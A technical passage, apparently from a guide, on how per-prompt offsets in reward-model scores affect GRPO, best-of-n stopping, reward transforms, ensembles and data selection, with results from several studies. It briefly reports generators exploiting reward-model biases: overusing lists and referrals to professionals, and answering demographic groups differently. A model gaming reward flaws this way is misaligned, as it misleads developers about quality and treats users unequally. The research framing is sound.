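Some descriptions overstate the effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO's formula as loudest about prompts that are "almost decided". For a group of eight with seven correct answers, the lone wrong answer does get a large advantage, −2.65, compared with −1 for each wrong answer in an evenly split group. But there is only one of it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update for the whole group. If k of G answers are correct,

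$$g = \sigma_G\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma_G = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average values of ∇ log π for the correct and incorrect answers. Without the division, the factor is σ_G² instead of σ_G. The seven-to-one group has a factor of 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it, and the evenly split group has 0.50 and 0.25. The even split has the larger factor in both cases, but dividing raises the lopsided group's factor from 44% of the even split's to 66%.

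Whether that is a fault depends on the aim. Training without the division maximises the average success rate p, while training with it, in large groups, maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which increases fastest when p is near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with measured success rates, the division raises extremely easy or hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

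There is little evidence from real language models. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO kept reasoning performance while using fewer tokens, but Dr. GRPO also removes a second feature of GRPO, the division of each response's loss by its length. That division weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, so removing it may explain the shorter responses. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the normalization one step at a time on a 1-billion-parameter model learning school maths. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO's accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

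All of these results concern answers marked right or wrong, which limits the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division changes the relative weights of two groups by at most a factor of 1.5. The standard deviation of reward-model scores has no such lower limit, and in the example with gaps of 0.2 and 4, the factor is 20.

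If a generator solves a problem 5% of the time, two-thirds of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one. A program that checks answers gives all eight a 0, so the group has no effect on training. A reward model gives the eight wrong answers slightly different scores, and GRPO scales these differences up to the same spread as in any other group. Some of the differences will be noise that would reverse if the reward model were retrained.

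There are also reasons to keep the division with reward models. A small gap in scores can separate a correct proof from a flawed one, and dividing stops prompts with large gaps from dominating the training. A developer who can't tell whether small gaps are noise or important differences could compare training with and without the division on the intended task, or leave out groups whose scores barely differ.

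### When the bias depends on the response's format

A per-prompt baseline removes only what all the responses to a prompt share. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an offset that attaches to a format as well as to the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = r'(x,y) + C(x, \bar y)$$

Here r′ is the score without the bias, and ȳ stands for the features that a prompt's responses share, such as the layout of an academic paper. If every training prompt requests a particular format and all its responses use it, raters never compare a technical article with an advertisement for the same prompt. The preference loss then does not directly determine the two formats' relative scores, and the reward model may learn to score one much higher.

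Different bonuses for different formats do no harm as long as every response has the requested format. But during reinforcement learning, a generator asked for an advertisement will sometimes write a technical article. If articles get the larger bonus, the article can outscore a proper advertisement. Subtracting a baseline for the prompt doesn't remove this difference, because the same baseline is subtracted from both scores.

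In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15. The gap is only 0.14, but if these were the only two responses in a GRPO group, the article would get an advantage of +1 and the advertisement −1.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, prompt bias calibration, adds a second output to the reward model. It predicts the average score for a prompt, and an extra term in the loss pulls it and the two responses' scores together:

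$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y^+) - C)^2 + (r(x,y^-) - C)^2\big]$$

The reward used to train the generator is then r − C. With this method, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. Subtracting C can't have caused the reversal, because this second output depends only on the prompt and so is the same for both responses. C works like a learned baseline. Any improvement in the ranking must come from the extra loss term's effect on the reward model, or from chance differences between training runs.

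Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an older and fairly weak generator, with PPO and got mixed results. Compared with ordinary RLHF, calibration alone raised the score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, from 29.5 to 31.6, but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 3.09 to 2.98. A version that also corrects for response length reached 3.67 on MT-Bench. Calibration alone also reduced the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 89.7% to 74.0%, and they acknowledge this kind of loss as a limitation. Their evidence that the bias exists is stronger than their evidence that this method removes it.

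### Swapping the person in the prompt

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, measured how much of a score comes from the prompt by holding the response fixed. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male, and kept the pairs where this should not affect the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions. A generator wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, scored each response under both prompts in the pair. The analysis covers only responses with no demographic words to swap, so the text was identical both times.

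The table gives the score under the white or male prompt minus the score under the black or female one.

| Attribute | Average difference | White or male prompt scored higher | Responses written for the white or male prompt | Responses written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.243 | 69.0% | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.236 | 73.8% | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The last two columns separate two effects. One, a, is a constant advantage for the white or male prompt. The other, b, is a bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. The difference is then a + b for responses written for the white or male prompt and a − b for responses written for the other prompt. For race, a is (0.331 + 0.153)/2 ≈ 0.24 and b is (0.331 − 0.153)/2 ≈ 0.09. For gender, a is about 0.23 and b about 0.15.

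The constant a is a prompt offset that adds the same amount to every response in a group, so it cancels in GRPO. The bonus b does not cancel, because it depends on the response. If two responses, one written for the female prompt and one for the male prompt, have equal scores when averaged over both prompts, each would lead by about 0.15 under its own prompt. That gap is small, equivalent to a preference of 54%, but because which response leads depends on the prompt, GRPO rewards the generator for answering men and women differently, even when their questions are the same.

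Demir and colleagues observed this when they ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with the same reward model, starting from a 4-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on prompts with no people in them. To compare responses written for two demographic groups, they swapped the demographic words and scored both sets under the same prompt. Before GRPO, the two sets scored about the same. Afterwards, responses written for the prompt's own group scored higher. Of the five training methods in the study, plain GRPO had the largest demographic gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people. The experiment covers one reward model and two attributes, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

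Correcting the bias by pushing the average scores of the two prompts in a pair together brings back the offset, because it compares scores across prompts. Even if the generator gave identical answers to both prompts, their averages would differ by about 0.24, and training would push the generator to close a gap that the reward model had created. The researchers' preferred method instead scores both sets of responses under the same prompt, after swapping the demographic words, and does this for each prompt in turn. The offset then cancels from each comparison. This method got the highest ratings from AI judges for treating the groups alike, and its reward on other prompts was similar to plain GRPO's. It slowed the growth of the bias but did not prevent it.

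## Measuring a score against a reference response or a percentile

After best-of-n selects the highest-scoring response, a developer may need to know whether that response is good enough to send to a user. A single cut-off score won't work for all prompts, because each prompt shifts the scores of its responses by a different amount. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) collected 960 responses to each of 100 prompts and found that the median score varied widely between prompts.

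A developer can instead compare the score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, such as a chosen reference response or the generator's other attempts. Another option is to train the reward model so that its offsets vary less between prompts.

### Subtracting a reference response's score

The developer picks a reference response to the prompt, scores it with the same reward model, and subtracts that score from the candidate's. This centered score is a gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the prompt's offset cancels. After any temperature correction, the sigmoid of the centered score is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the candidate to the reference.

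Centering leaves the ranking within a prompt unchanged, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski confirmed on 378 prompts with eighteen centerings. But it discards any useful information in the offset it removes, which can make selection across prompts worse.

The choice of reference decides what the result means. Suppose a candidate scores 3.2:

| Reference response | Its score | Centered score | Probability that a rater prefers the candidate |
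|---|---|---|---|
| A canned refusal | −1.0 | 4.2 | 99% |
| The generator's median response | 2.4 | 0.8 | 69% |
| The generator's 85th-percentile response | 3.4 | −0.2 | 45% |
| An expert's answer | 5.0 | −1.8 | 14% |

All four probabilities can be accurate at once. A developer who requires a probability of at least 50% would accept the candidate against either of the first two references and reject it against the others.

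### Training a generator to beat the reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, work out how to train a generator once the reference is fixed. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. The ideal generator would then write what the original generator, π₀, writes when its response happens to be good. By Bayes' rule, this means reweighting each response by its probability of being good:

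$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1 this is exactly the distribution of good responses, and a smaller β favours them more strongly. Training with a reward u and a KL penalty of strength β leads to a generator proportional to π₀(y | x) e^(u/β), by the formula for π* in the previous section. The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of the probability of being good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is

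$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The theorem assumes that "good" means "preferred to this reference", that the Bradley–Terry model holds with accurate score gaps, and that training reaches the optimum of the penalized objective. It doesn't require the reference itself to be high-quality.

The log-sigmoid mainly affects responses that already beat the reference. Suppose raters prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would see little difference between two such responses, and that a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. Well below the reference, the log-sigmoid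 has almost no effect on score differences. If the preference rates are 0.1% and 1%, the factor is about 10 with or without it.

The reference therefore sets the score above which training does less to improve a response. If the reference is too low, nearly every response beats it and training stops improving them. If it is too high, the transformed reward is almost the same as the raw score minus a constant, so the transformation has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest the 85th percentile of the original generator's scores as a default.

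Taking the log-sigmoid of an uncentered score would make training depend on the arbitrary offset. For scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the transformed rewards differ by 0.35. Adding 5 to both scores reduces the difference to 0.003, although the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred is still 82%.

### Results with transformed rewards

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two of Anthropic's preference datasets, with about 44,000 examples for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the references. A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so for that dataset they scored 64 responses to each prompt and trained two models to predict the mean and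 standard deviation of a prompt's scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the 85th percentile is the mean plus about 1.04 standard deviations.

The results were judged by two AI evaluators. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and a helpful response counted as a win if it scored above the original generator's 85th percentile. The other was a larger PaLM 2 model, which compared responses in both orders. The transformed rewards did better than the raw ones with both evaluators, at every distance from the original generator. The second evaluator matters because Eisenstein and colleagues found, in similar experiments, that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward model can overestimate performance.

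The generators trained on transformed rewards received fewer very low and very high scores. They also less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, both of which the reward models scored too highly.

Neither step of the transformation improved performance alone. Centering without the log-sigmoid didn't change performance, as expected, since an offset doesn't change the optimal generator. Using the log-sigmoid without centering gave worse results than training on raw scores.

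The same approach can combine reward models for different qualities. If raters' judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the probability of being good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities, so the transformed rewards add:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_{\text{ref},i})\big)$$

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two qualities, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw centered scores have the same sum, because the second response's excellent score on one quality makes up for its mediocre score on the other. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so training on transformed rewards favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. In tests of both best-of-n and PPO, the transformed sum produced more responses that beat the original generator's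 median on both qualities than any of nine weighted sums of raw scores did.

### Comparing a score with the generator's own range

A developer who has no reference can use the generator's other responses as the standard. Kalayci and colleagues take as their benchmark κ the 99th percentile of the scores that a generator's responses to the prompt receive. They then convert a response's score v into an acceptance rate:

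$$\text{AR}(v) = \min\{\,2\sigma(v - \kappa),\; 1\,\}$$

If a response scores one point below the benchmark (v = κ − 1), the reward model predicts that 27% of raters would prefer it to a response at the benchmark, since σ(−1) = 0.27. The acceptance rate is twice this, or 0.54.

| Score relative to the benchmark | Predicted preference over the benchmark | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or higher | 50% or more | 1.00 |
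| −0.5 | 38% | 0.76 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.54 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.24 |
| −3 | 5% | 0.09 |

Kalayci and colleagues describe the acceptance rate as an approximation to the probability that a user accepts the response. But the doubling is a convention that gives a response at the benchmark an acceptance rate of 1. It isn't based on data about what users accept, so a rate of 0.54 does not mean that 54% of users would be satisfied. The rate also depends on the scale of the scores. If the reward model's score gaps are twice as large as they should be, a response one point below the benchmark should have an acceptance rate of 0.76, not 0.54.

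### Deciding when to stop sampling

Kalayci and colleagues use the acceptance rate to decide how many responses to generate. Their starting point is Pandora's box, a classic problem in which each box costs something to open and contains a random prize, and the player keeps the best prize found. Each new response is a box with cost c. If the distribution of prizes u is known, the optimal rule is to stop once the best prize so far reaches a threshold τ, at which one more box is worth exactly what it costs:

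$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(u - \tau,\, 0)\big] = c$$

Suppose a new response's acceptance rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The left side is then (1 − τ)²/2. If each response costs 0.002, in units where an accepted response is worth 1, the threshold is 0.94 and the search takes about 16 responses on average. If each costs 0.0002, the threshold rises to 0.98 and the search takes 50 responses on average.

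In practice the distribution is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it while sampling:

1. Generate a minimum number of responses and score them.
2. Fit a curve to the exponentials of the scores above the median, and use it to estimate the benchmark κ.
3. Calculate the threshold, allowing for the uncertainty in the fit.
4. Stop if the best response's acceptance rate has reached the threshold. Otherwise generate another response and repeat from step 2.

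A developer who finds it hard to price each response can set a target acceptance rate instead. With a target of 0.9, the search stops once the best score is within 0.2 of the estimated benchmark.

The researchers tested this on 200 prompts from two datasets, with four generators of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, for a total of 1,600 combinations. To reach target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the adaptive method needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than best-of-n with a fixed n, and the savings were largest for the strictest targets. When both methods generated the same number of responses on average, the adaptive one found the higher-scoring response more than 54% of the time at most of the cost settings. These comparisons use the reward models' own scores, so they measure how few responses the method needs to find high scores, not whether people would like the responses.

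*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) applies a similar idea to a batch of prompts with a shared budget. It first draws a few responses to every prompt to estimate each score distribution, then uses the rest of the budget where another response should raise the best score most. In the paper's example, each response has a 95% chance of success on one prompt and a 5% chance on another. Splitting a budget of 50 responses equally solves 1.72 prompts on average. Trying each prompt 10 times and giving the remaining 30 attempts to whichever is still unsolved raises this to 1.87. In tests with 12 pairs of generators and reward models, the method was competitive with an equal split of a 20% larger budget.

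Prompt offsets don't affect this allocation, because the gain from another response is a difference between scores for the same prompt. But if one prompt's scores are ten times as widely spread as another's, its expected gain is ten times as large, so it gets more of the budget even if its responses differ no more in quality.

### Using the percentile itself

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, criticize the acceptance rate as heuristic and "less principled" than their alternative, which is simply the response's percentile. They replace a score with its value under the cumulative distribution function of the prompt's scores:

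$$F_x(v) = P\big(r(x,y) < v\big), \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

A response's percentile is the probability that a new response from the same generator would score lower. Unlike the acceptance rate, it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling them all doesn't change any percentile. It also doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model.

Percentiles also simplify the decision to continue. For continuous scores, a new response is equally likely to land at any percentile, whatever the prompt. If the best response so far is at percentile u (as a fraction), N more responses raise the best percentile on average by

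$$\text{EI}(u, N) = \frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

Starting from the 95th percentile, generating 20 more responses adds an average of 1.9 percentage points. Starting from the 99th, it adds only 0.09. If a developer considers a gain of one percentage point worth generating 20 responses, the extra batch is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

Unlike the acceptance rate, the percentile ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose the scores for two prompts are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. The median response is at the 50th percentile for both prompts, but its acceptance rate is 0.88 for the first, where all the responses score about the same, and 0.02 for the second. If the reward model's gaps are well calibrated, the acceptance rate is more informative, since raters would barely notice the difference between the median and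 the best response to the first prompt. The percentile is safer if the gaps are unreliable.

Estimating a percentile from a small sample is difficult. With 64 responses, the standard error at the 85th percentile is about 4.5 percentage points. The highest of 10 responses has only a 10% chance of being above the true 99th percentile. Jacobson and colleagues found that their first estimate of the best response's percentile was too high on average, which would end the search too early. They corrected it with a model trained on other prompts.

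Their method generates responses in at most two batches, because generating them one at a time, as in Kalayci and colleagues' main experiments, would keep users waiting. When waiting time was not counted, it matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer responses. It would have used 25.0% fewer had it known each prompt's true distribution, so estimation error eliminated more than half of its potential saving. The best possible method that generates one response at a time would use 48.75% fewer. When waiting time was counted, the reduction in total cost ranged from zero to 28%, depending on the assumptions about server delays.

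These results come from simulations using stored scores. Jacobson and colleagues say that AI wrote most of the simulation code and that they did not review all of it line by line, so independent replication would be especially useful.

### Limiting the offset during training

Developers can also reduce the offset in the reward model itself. The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use to pull scores towards zero applies to the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair:

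$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

(The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would push the scores away from zero. The loss here has the sign that the text describes.)

The first term depends only on the gap between the two scores and the second only on their sum, so the penalty can set the offset without shrinking the gap. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 for one prompt and −1.0 and −2.5 for another both become 0.75 and −0.75. Penalizing the square of each score separately would also shrink the gap, because r₊² + r₋² equals half the squared sum plus half the squared gap.

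After this training, a score of zero means a response is roughly average among those that raters compared for a prompt, and a positive score means it is above that average. On a new prompt, the network has to estimate the average and may get it wrong.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, by Hong and colleagues, uses a looser constraint, which pushes the sum of all scores in a training batch towards zero. Prompts in a batch can still have very different offsets, since scores of 5.0 and 3.5 for one prompt and −3.5 and −5.0 for another add up to zero. But the sum can be zero in every possible batch only if each pair of scores adds up to zero, so training on many random batches still constrains each offset somewhat.

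The two penalties have different purposes. Hong and colleagues wanted to prevent extreme scores, which they link to reward models that fit their training data but fail on new inputs. They report accuracy gains of more than 5% on complex preference tasks. A generator trained with one of their reward models produced responses that were 40% shorter, while its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose by 7%. These are improvements in ranking and training, so they don't show that scores for different prompts became comparable.

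Penalizing the sum of the two scores in each pair may do little for ranking accuracy, since it leaves the gap between them unchanged. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tried weights from 0 to 0.1 for this penalty and left it out of its standard training.

### Combining reward models by minimum or median

When developers combine several reward models by minimum or median, differences in the models' offsets can reverse the choice between two responses. Suppose three models score responses A and B to the same prompt:

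| | A | B | A, centered | B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Model 3 | 12 | 9 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Median | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Mean | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.3 | −2.0 |

Models 2 and 3 prefer A by 3 points, while model 1 prefers B by 1 point. The raw minimum comes from model 1 for both responses, so it favours B, but subtracting each model's average from its scores first makes the minimum favour A. The raw median gets the order right here, but it always comes from model 2, whose offset is in the middle, so it would be wrong whenever model 2 was wrong.

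With raw scores, subtracting the standard deviation also picks B, because most of the spread comes from the offsets. The mean needs no correction because its gap is 1.7 both before and after centering.

Removing the offsets makes the minimum and median meaningful, but not necessarily better than the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues combined scores from five reward models at a time and found only small differences between the methods. The mean was usually best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. The choice of models mattered more than the method. On a summarization task, best-of-n with a single large reward model produced summaries that beat the original generator's 85.3% of the time. Averaging scores from five models that differed only in their preference training raised this to 87.3%, and averaging scores from five that also differed in their pretraining raised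 it to 90%.

No way of combining scores removes an error that all the models share. When the researchers trained a generator for helpfulness with such an ensemble, the share of its answers formatted as lists grew to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human preference data.

### A high rank among poor responses

Comparing a response with others from the same generator can't show that it is good. Suppose a generator gets a maths problem right 0.5% of the time. Even if the reward model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, half of the responses above the 99th percentile are wrong, and these wrong responses still have an acceptance rate of 1. If the generator never solves the problem, its 99th-percentile response is a high-scoring wrong answer.

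The opposite error occurs on easy problems. If 95% of a generator's answers are correct, most of those below the median are correct too, but a percentile threshold rejects them. Adaptive stopping then keeps generating responses even though the first one was probably correct.

The training penalty has the same weakness as a reference taken from the generator. It pulls the average score for each prompt towards zero, whether raters compared two excellent answers or two useless ones, so a score of 0.75 means only that a response is probably better than the alternatives.

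Only a reference of known quality can set an absolute standard. Wang and colleagues' canned refusals come close to this for harmlessness, since a refusal is harmless no matter how capable the generator is. For helpfulness or correctness, someone has to write or check an acceptable answer to each prompt. A developer can do this for a fixed test set, but not for new questions as users ask them.

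## Selecting responses across many prompts

A developer building a training set may score several responses to each of many prompts and keep the best 30% of the whole pool. This compares responses to different prompts, so the offsets affect which ones the developer keeps. Suppose the two responses to one prompt score 4.0 and 3.0, and the two responses to another score 1.5 and −0.5. If the developer keeps the two with the highest raw scores, both are responses to the first prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average changes the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 for the first prompt and 1.0 and −1.0 for the second, so the developer keeps one response to each.

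One argument for subtracting each prompt's average score is that the averages are arbitrary, since the training data never compared the two prompts. But a network that scores every prompt with the same weights may have learned to score four failed programs for one prompt below four working ones for another, and subtracting the averages would discard that information. The pairwise training loss is the same whether or not the averages are informative, so settling the question takes independent ratings of the responses that each method selects.

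### Raw and centered scores on HelpSteer

Poolwise, a protocol by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, measures this directly. From a pool of N responses it keeps the fraction q with the highest scores, and averages their human ratings u:

$$U_q = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{kept}} u_i, \qquad K = \text{round}(qN)$$

Their main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer with four responses each. One annotator had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 30% of the 1,512 responses leaves 454. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83, and selecting the responses with the highest human ratings would give 3.73. Selecting by the raw scores of the six reward models whose between-prompt shares they had measured gave between 3.20 and 3.33, or 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection.

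The researchers then centered the scores by subtracting the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt from each candidate's score. Two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each wrote six of the reference responses for every prompt. Centering left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but made the selection worse for all six reward models.

| Reward model | Average rating, raw scores | Change after centering | Selection replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed |
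|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

The last three columns explain the loss. The average rating changes by the fraction of responses replaced times the difference between the average ratings of the added and removed responses. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33, a loss of about three-quarters of its advantage over random selection.

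The added responses have lower ratings because centering favours the best response to a prompt even when all four responses are poor. After centering, between 29 and 102 fewer of the 454 responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates, and between 28 and 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated. The loss appeared whether the researchers kept 10% or 70% of the pool.

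Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated how much the raw selection could improve if they left each prompt's ranking fixed and changed only how many responses they kept from each prompt. The best distribution would raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055 points. Some of this possible improvement must be noise because each response has only one rating, but the results suggest that more accurate levels would improve the selection more than finer rankings within prompts.

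### How much the levels are worth

On HelpSteer, a prompt's average reward-model score is related to how highly people rated its responses. When the researchers averaged a model's scores over half of each prompt's responses and the human ratings over the other half, the two averages had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.31 across prompts. The average human ratings of the two halves had a correlation of only 0.38, so the reward models came fairly close.

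A developer need not choose between keeping the whole offset and removing it. With μ as the average score of a prompt's reference responses, one can fit

$$\hat u = a + b_W\,(r - \mu) + b_B\,\mu$$

to human ratings. If the two weights are equal, this ranks responses exactly as the raw scores do, and if b_B is zero it ranks them by centered score. The researchers fitted the weights on half of the prompts and selected from the other half. Compared with raw scores, the average rating changed by between −0.011 and +0.018, which is no clear improvement. In a separate test, they subtracted only a fraction of μ and chose the fraction on half of the prompts. The best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was 0.1.

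Other predictors used only prompt-level information, so they gave all four responses to a prompt the same value. For the two Skywork models, the responses these predictors selected had average ratings of 3.05 and 3.15, higher than the 2.94 and 2.95 from predictors that used only centered scores. For the other four models, the centered scores did better, with averages of 3.05 to 3.23 compared with 3.02 to 3.14. The raw scores, which contain both kinds of information, did better than either kind alone.

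How much the levels help selection depends on the pool. Human helpfulness ratings differ noticeably between prompts in HelpSteer but hardly at all in HelpSteer2, so removing the levels should lower the ratings of the selected responses less in HelpSteer2. Each prompt there has two responses, so the researchers removed the levels by subtracting the other response's score from each response's score. The average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.01 and 0.03 for the two Skywork models, and by 0.13 to 0.24 for the other four.

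Raw scores can also be biased by prompt length. In a test on 356 single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, split at the median length, all 17 reward models gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings showed no clear difference. Selecting by raw score would therefore tend to leave out long prompts. A developer who needs every kind of prompt in the training set can keep a fixed number of responses for each prompt and accept a lower average rating.

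### Summaries and checkable instructions

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the comparison on two other test sets. RoSE has 500 news articles with eight summaries each, and measures how many of the facts in a reference summary each one includes, as a fraction from 0 to 1. Centering lowered this fraction for five of the six reward models, by up to 0.052. The exception was ArmoRM, whose result rose by 0.003, a change too small to distinguish from zero. (One of the five decreases was also too small.)

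IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and the researchers generated six responses to each. For all six models, centering lowered the fraction of selected responses that followed every instruction, by 0.059 to 0.107. This happened because the choice of prompt often mattered more than the choice among its responses. All six responses passed the check on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54, so on half of the prompts, ranking responses to the same prompt makes no difference. The 218 easy prompts alone supply 1,308 passing responses, more than the 974 that the test keeps.

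Language-model judges showed the same pattern on HelpSteer. The researchers averaged ten ratings per response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When they selected responses by raw average, people rated the selected responses 3.23 and 3.26, and centering lowered these figures by 0.10 and 0.22. These judges were not trained with a Bradley–Terry loss on this data, so raw levels are useful beyond pairwise reward models.

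The two additional test sets differ from HelpSteer in subject, source and measure, so we can't tell which of these differences affects the loss from centering. The loss also depends on which model writes the reference responses. Using only the six Qwen responses made it 0.03 to 0.09 points larger, while six responses from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, made it smaller.

More importantly, training on higher-rated data may not produce a better model. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on preference data filtered by raw score and another on data filtered by centered score. The two filtered sets shared a little under half of their contents. AI judges showed no preference between the two trained models and preferred each to the untrained model only 50% to 51% of the time. But the judges often reversed their verdicts when the responses were shown in the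 opposite order, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

### Reusing a threshold

A developer might set a threshold once and accept every later response that scores above it, instead of ranking each new pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set each model's threshold to keep 30% of the responses in half of HelpSteer. On the other half, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, the thresholds kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Only Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 stayed near the target, at 32% to 33%.

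The larger selections had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39 on HelpSteer2, about the same as on the half of HelpSteer used to set the threshold. But the share of responses rated below 2 rose from 0.4–3.1% to 3.4–8.5%. The two datasets had different raters and rating procedures, so their ratings are hard to compare exactly. Developers who need a certain amount of data should rank the new pool and take the top fraction. If they need to limit bad responses, they should rate a sample of the new data before reusing an old threshold.

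### Training on ratings

Changing the training data can give prompts a common scale from the start. If a reward model learns to predict human ratings h by minimising squared error, the loss for the n responses to one prompt splits into two parts. Writing eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ for the error on each response,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

Adding an offset c to every score for the prompt leaves the first part unchanged and turns the second into (r̄ + c − h̄)², which is smallest at c = h̄ − r̄. If two responses have scores of 2.0 and 0.5 and ratings of 4 and 3, the loss is 5.13, and the second part accounts for 5.06 of it. Adding 2.25 to both scores reduces the loss to 0.06 without changing the gap between them.

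Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test whether the second part causes the improvement in selection. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters in three ways, using groups of four responses from 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One version used the correct average rating h̄ for each prompt, another used average ratings shuffled among the prompts, and the third omitted the second part, leaving the offset as free as in pairwise training. Shuffling the ratings tests whether any benefit comes from the information in the averages or merely from having a target. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 other prompts.

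| Model size | Average-rating target | Average rating of the best 30% | Accuracy on pairs within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | none | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | none | 3.20 | 74.2% |

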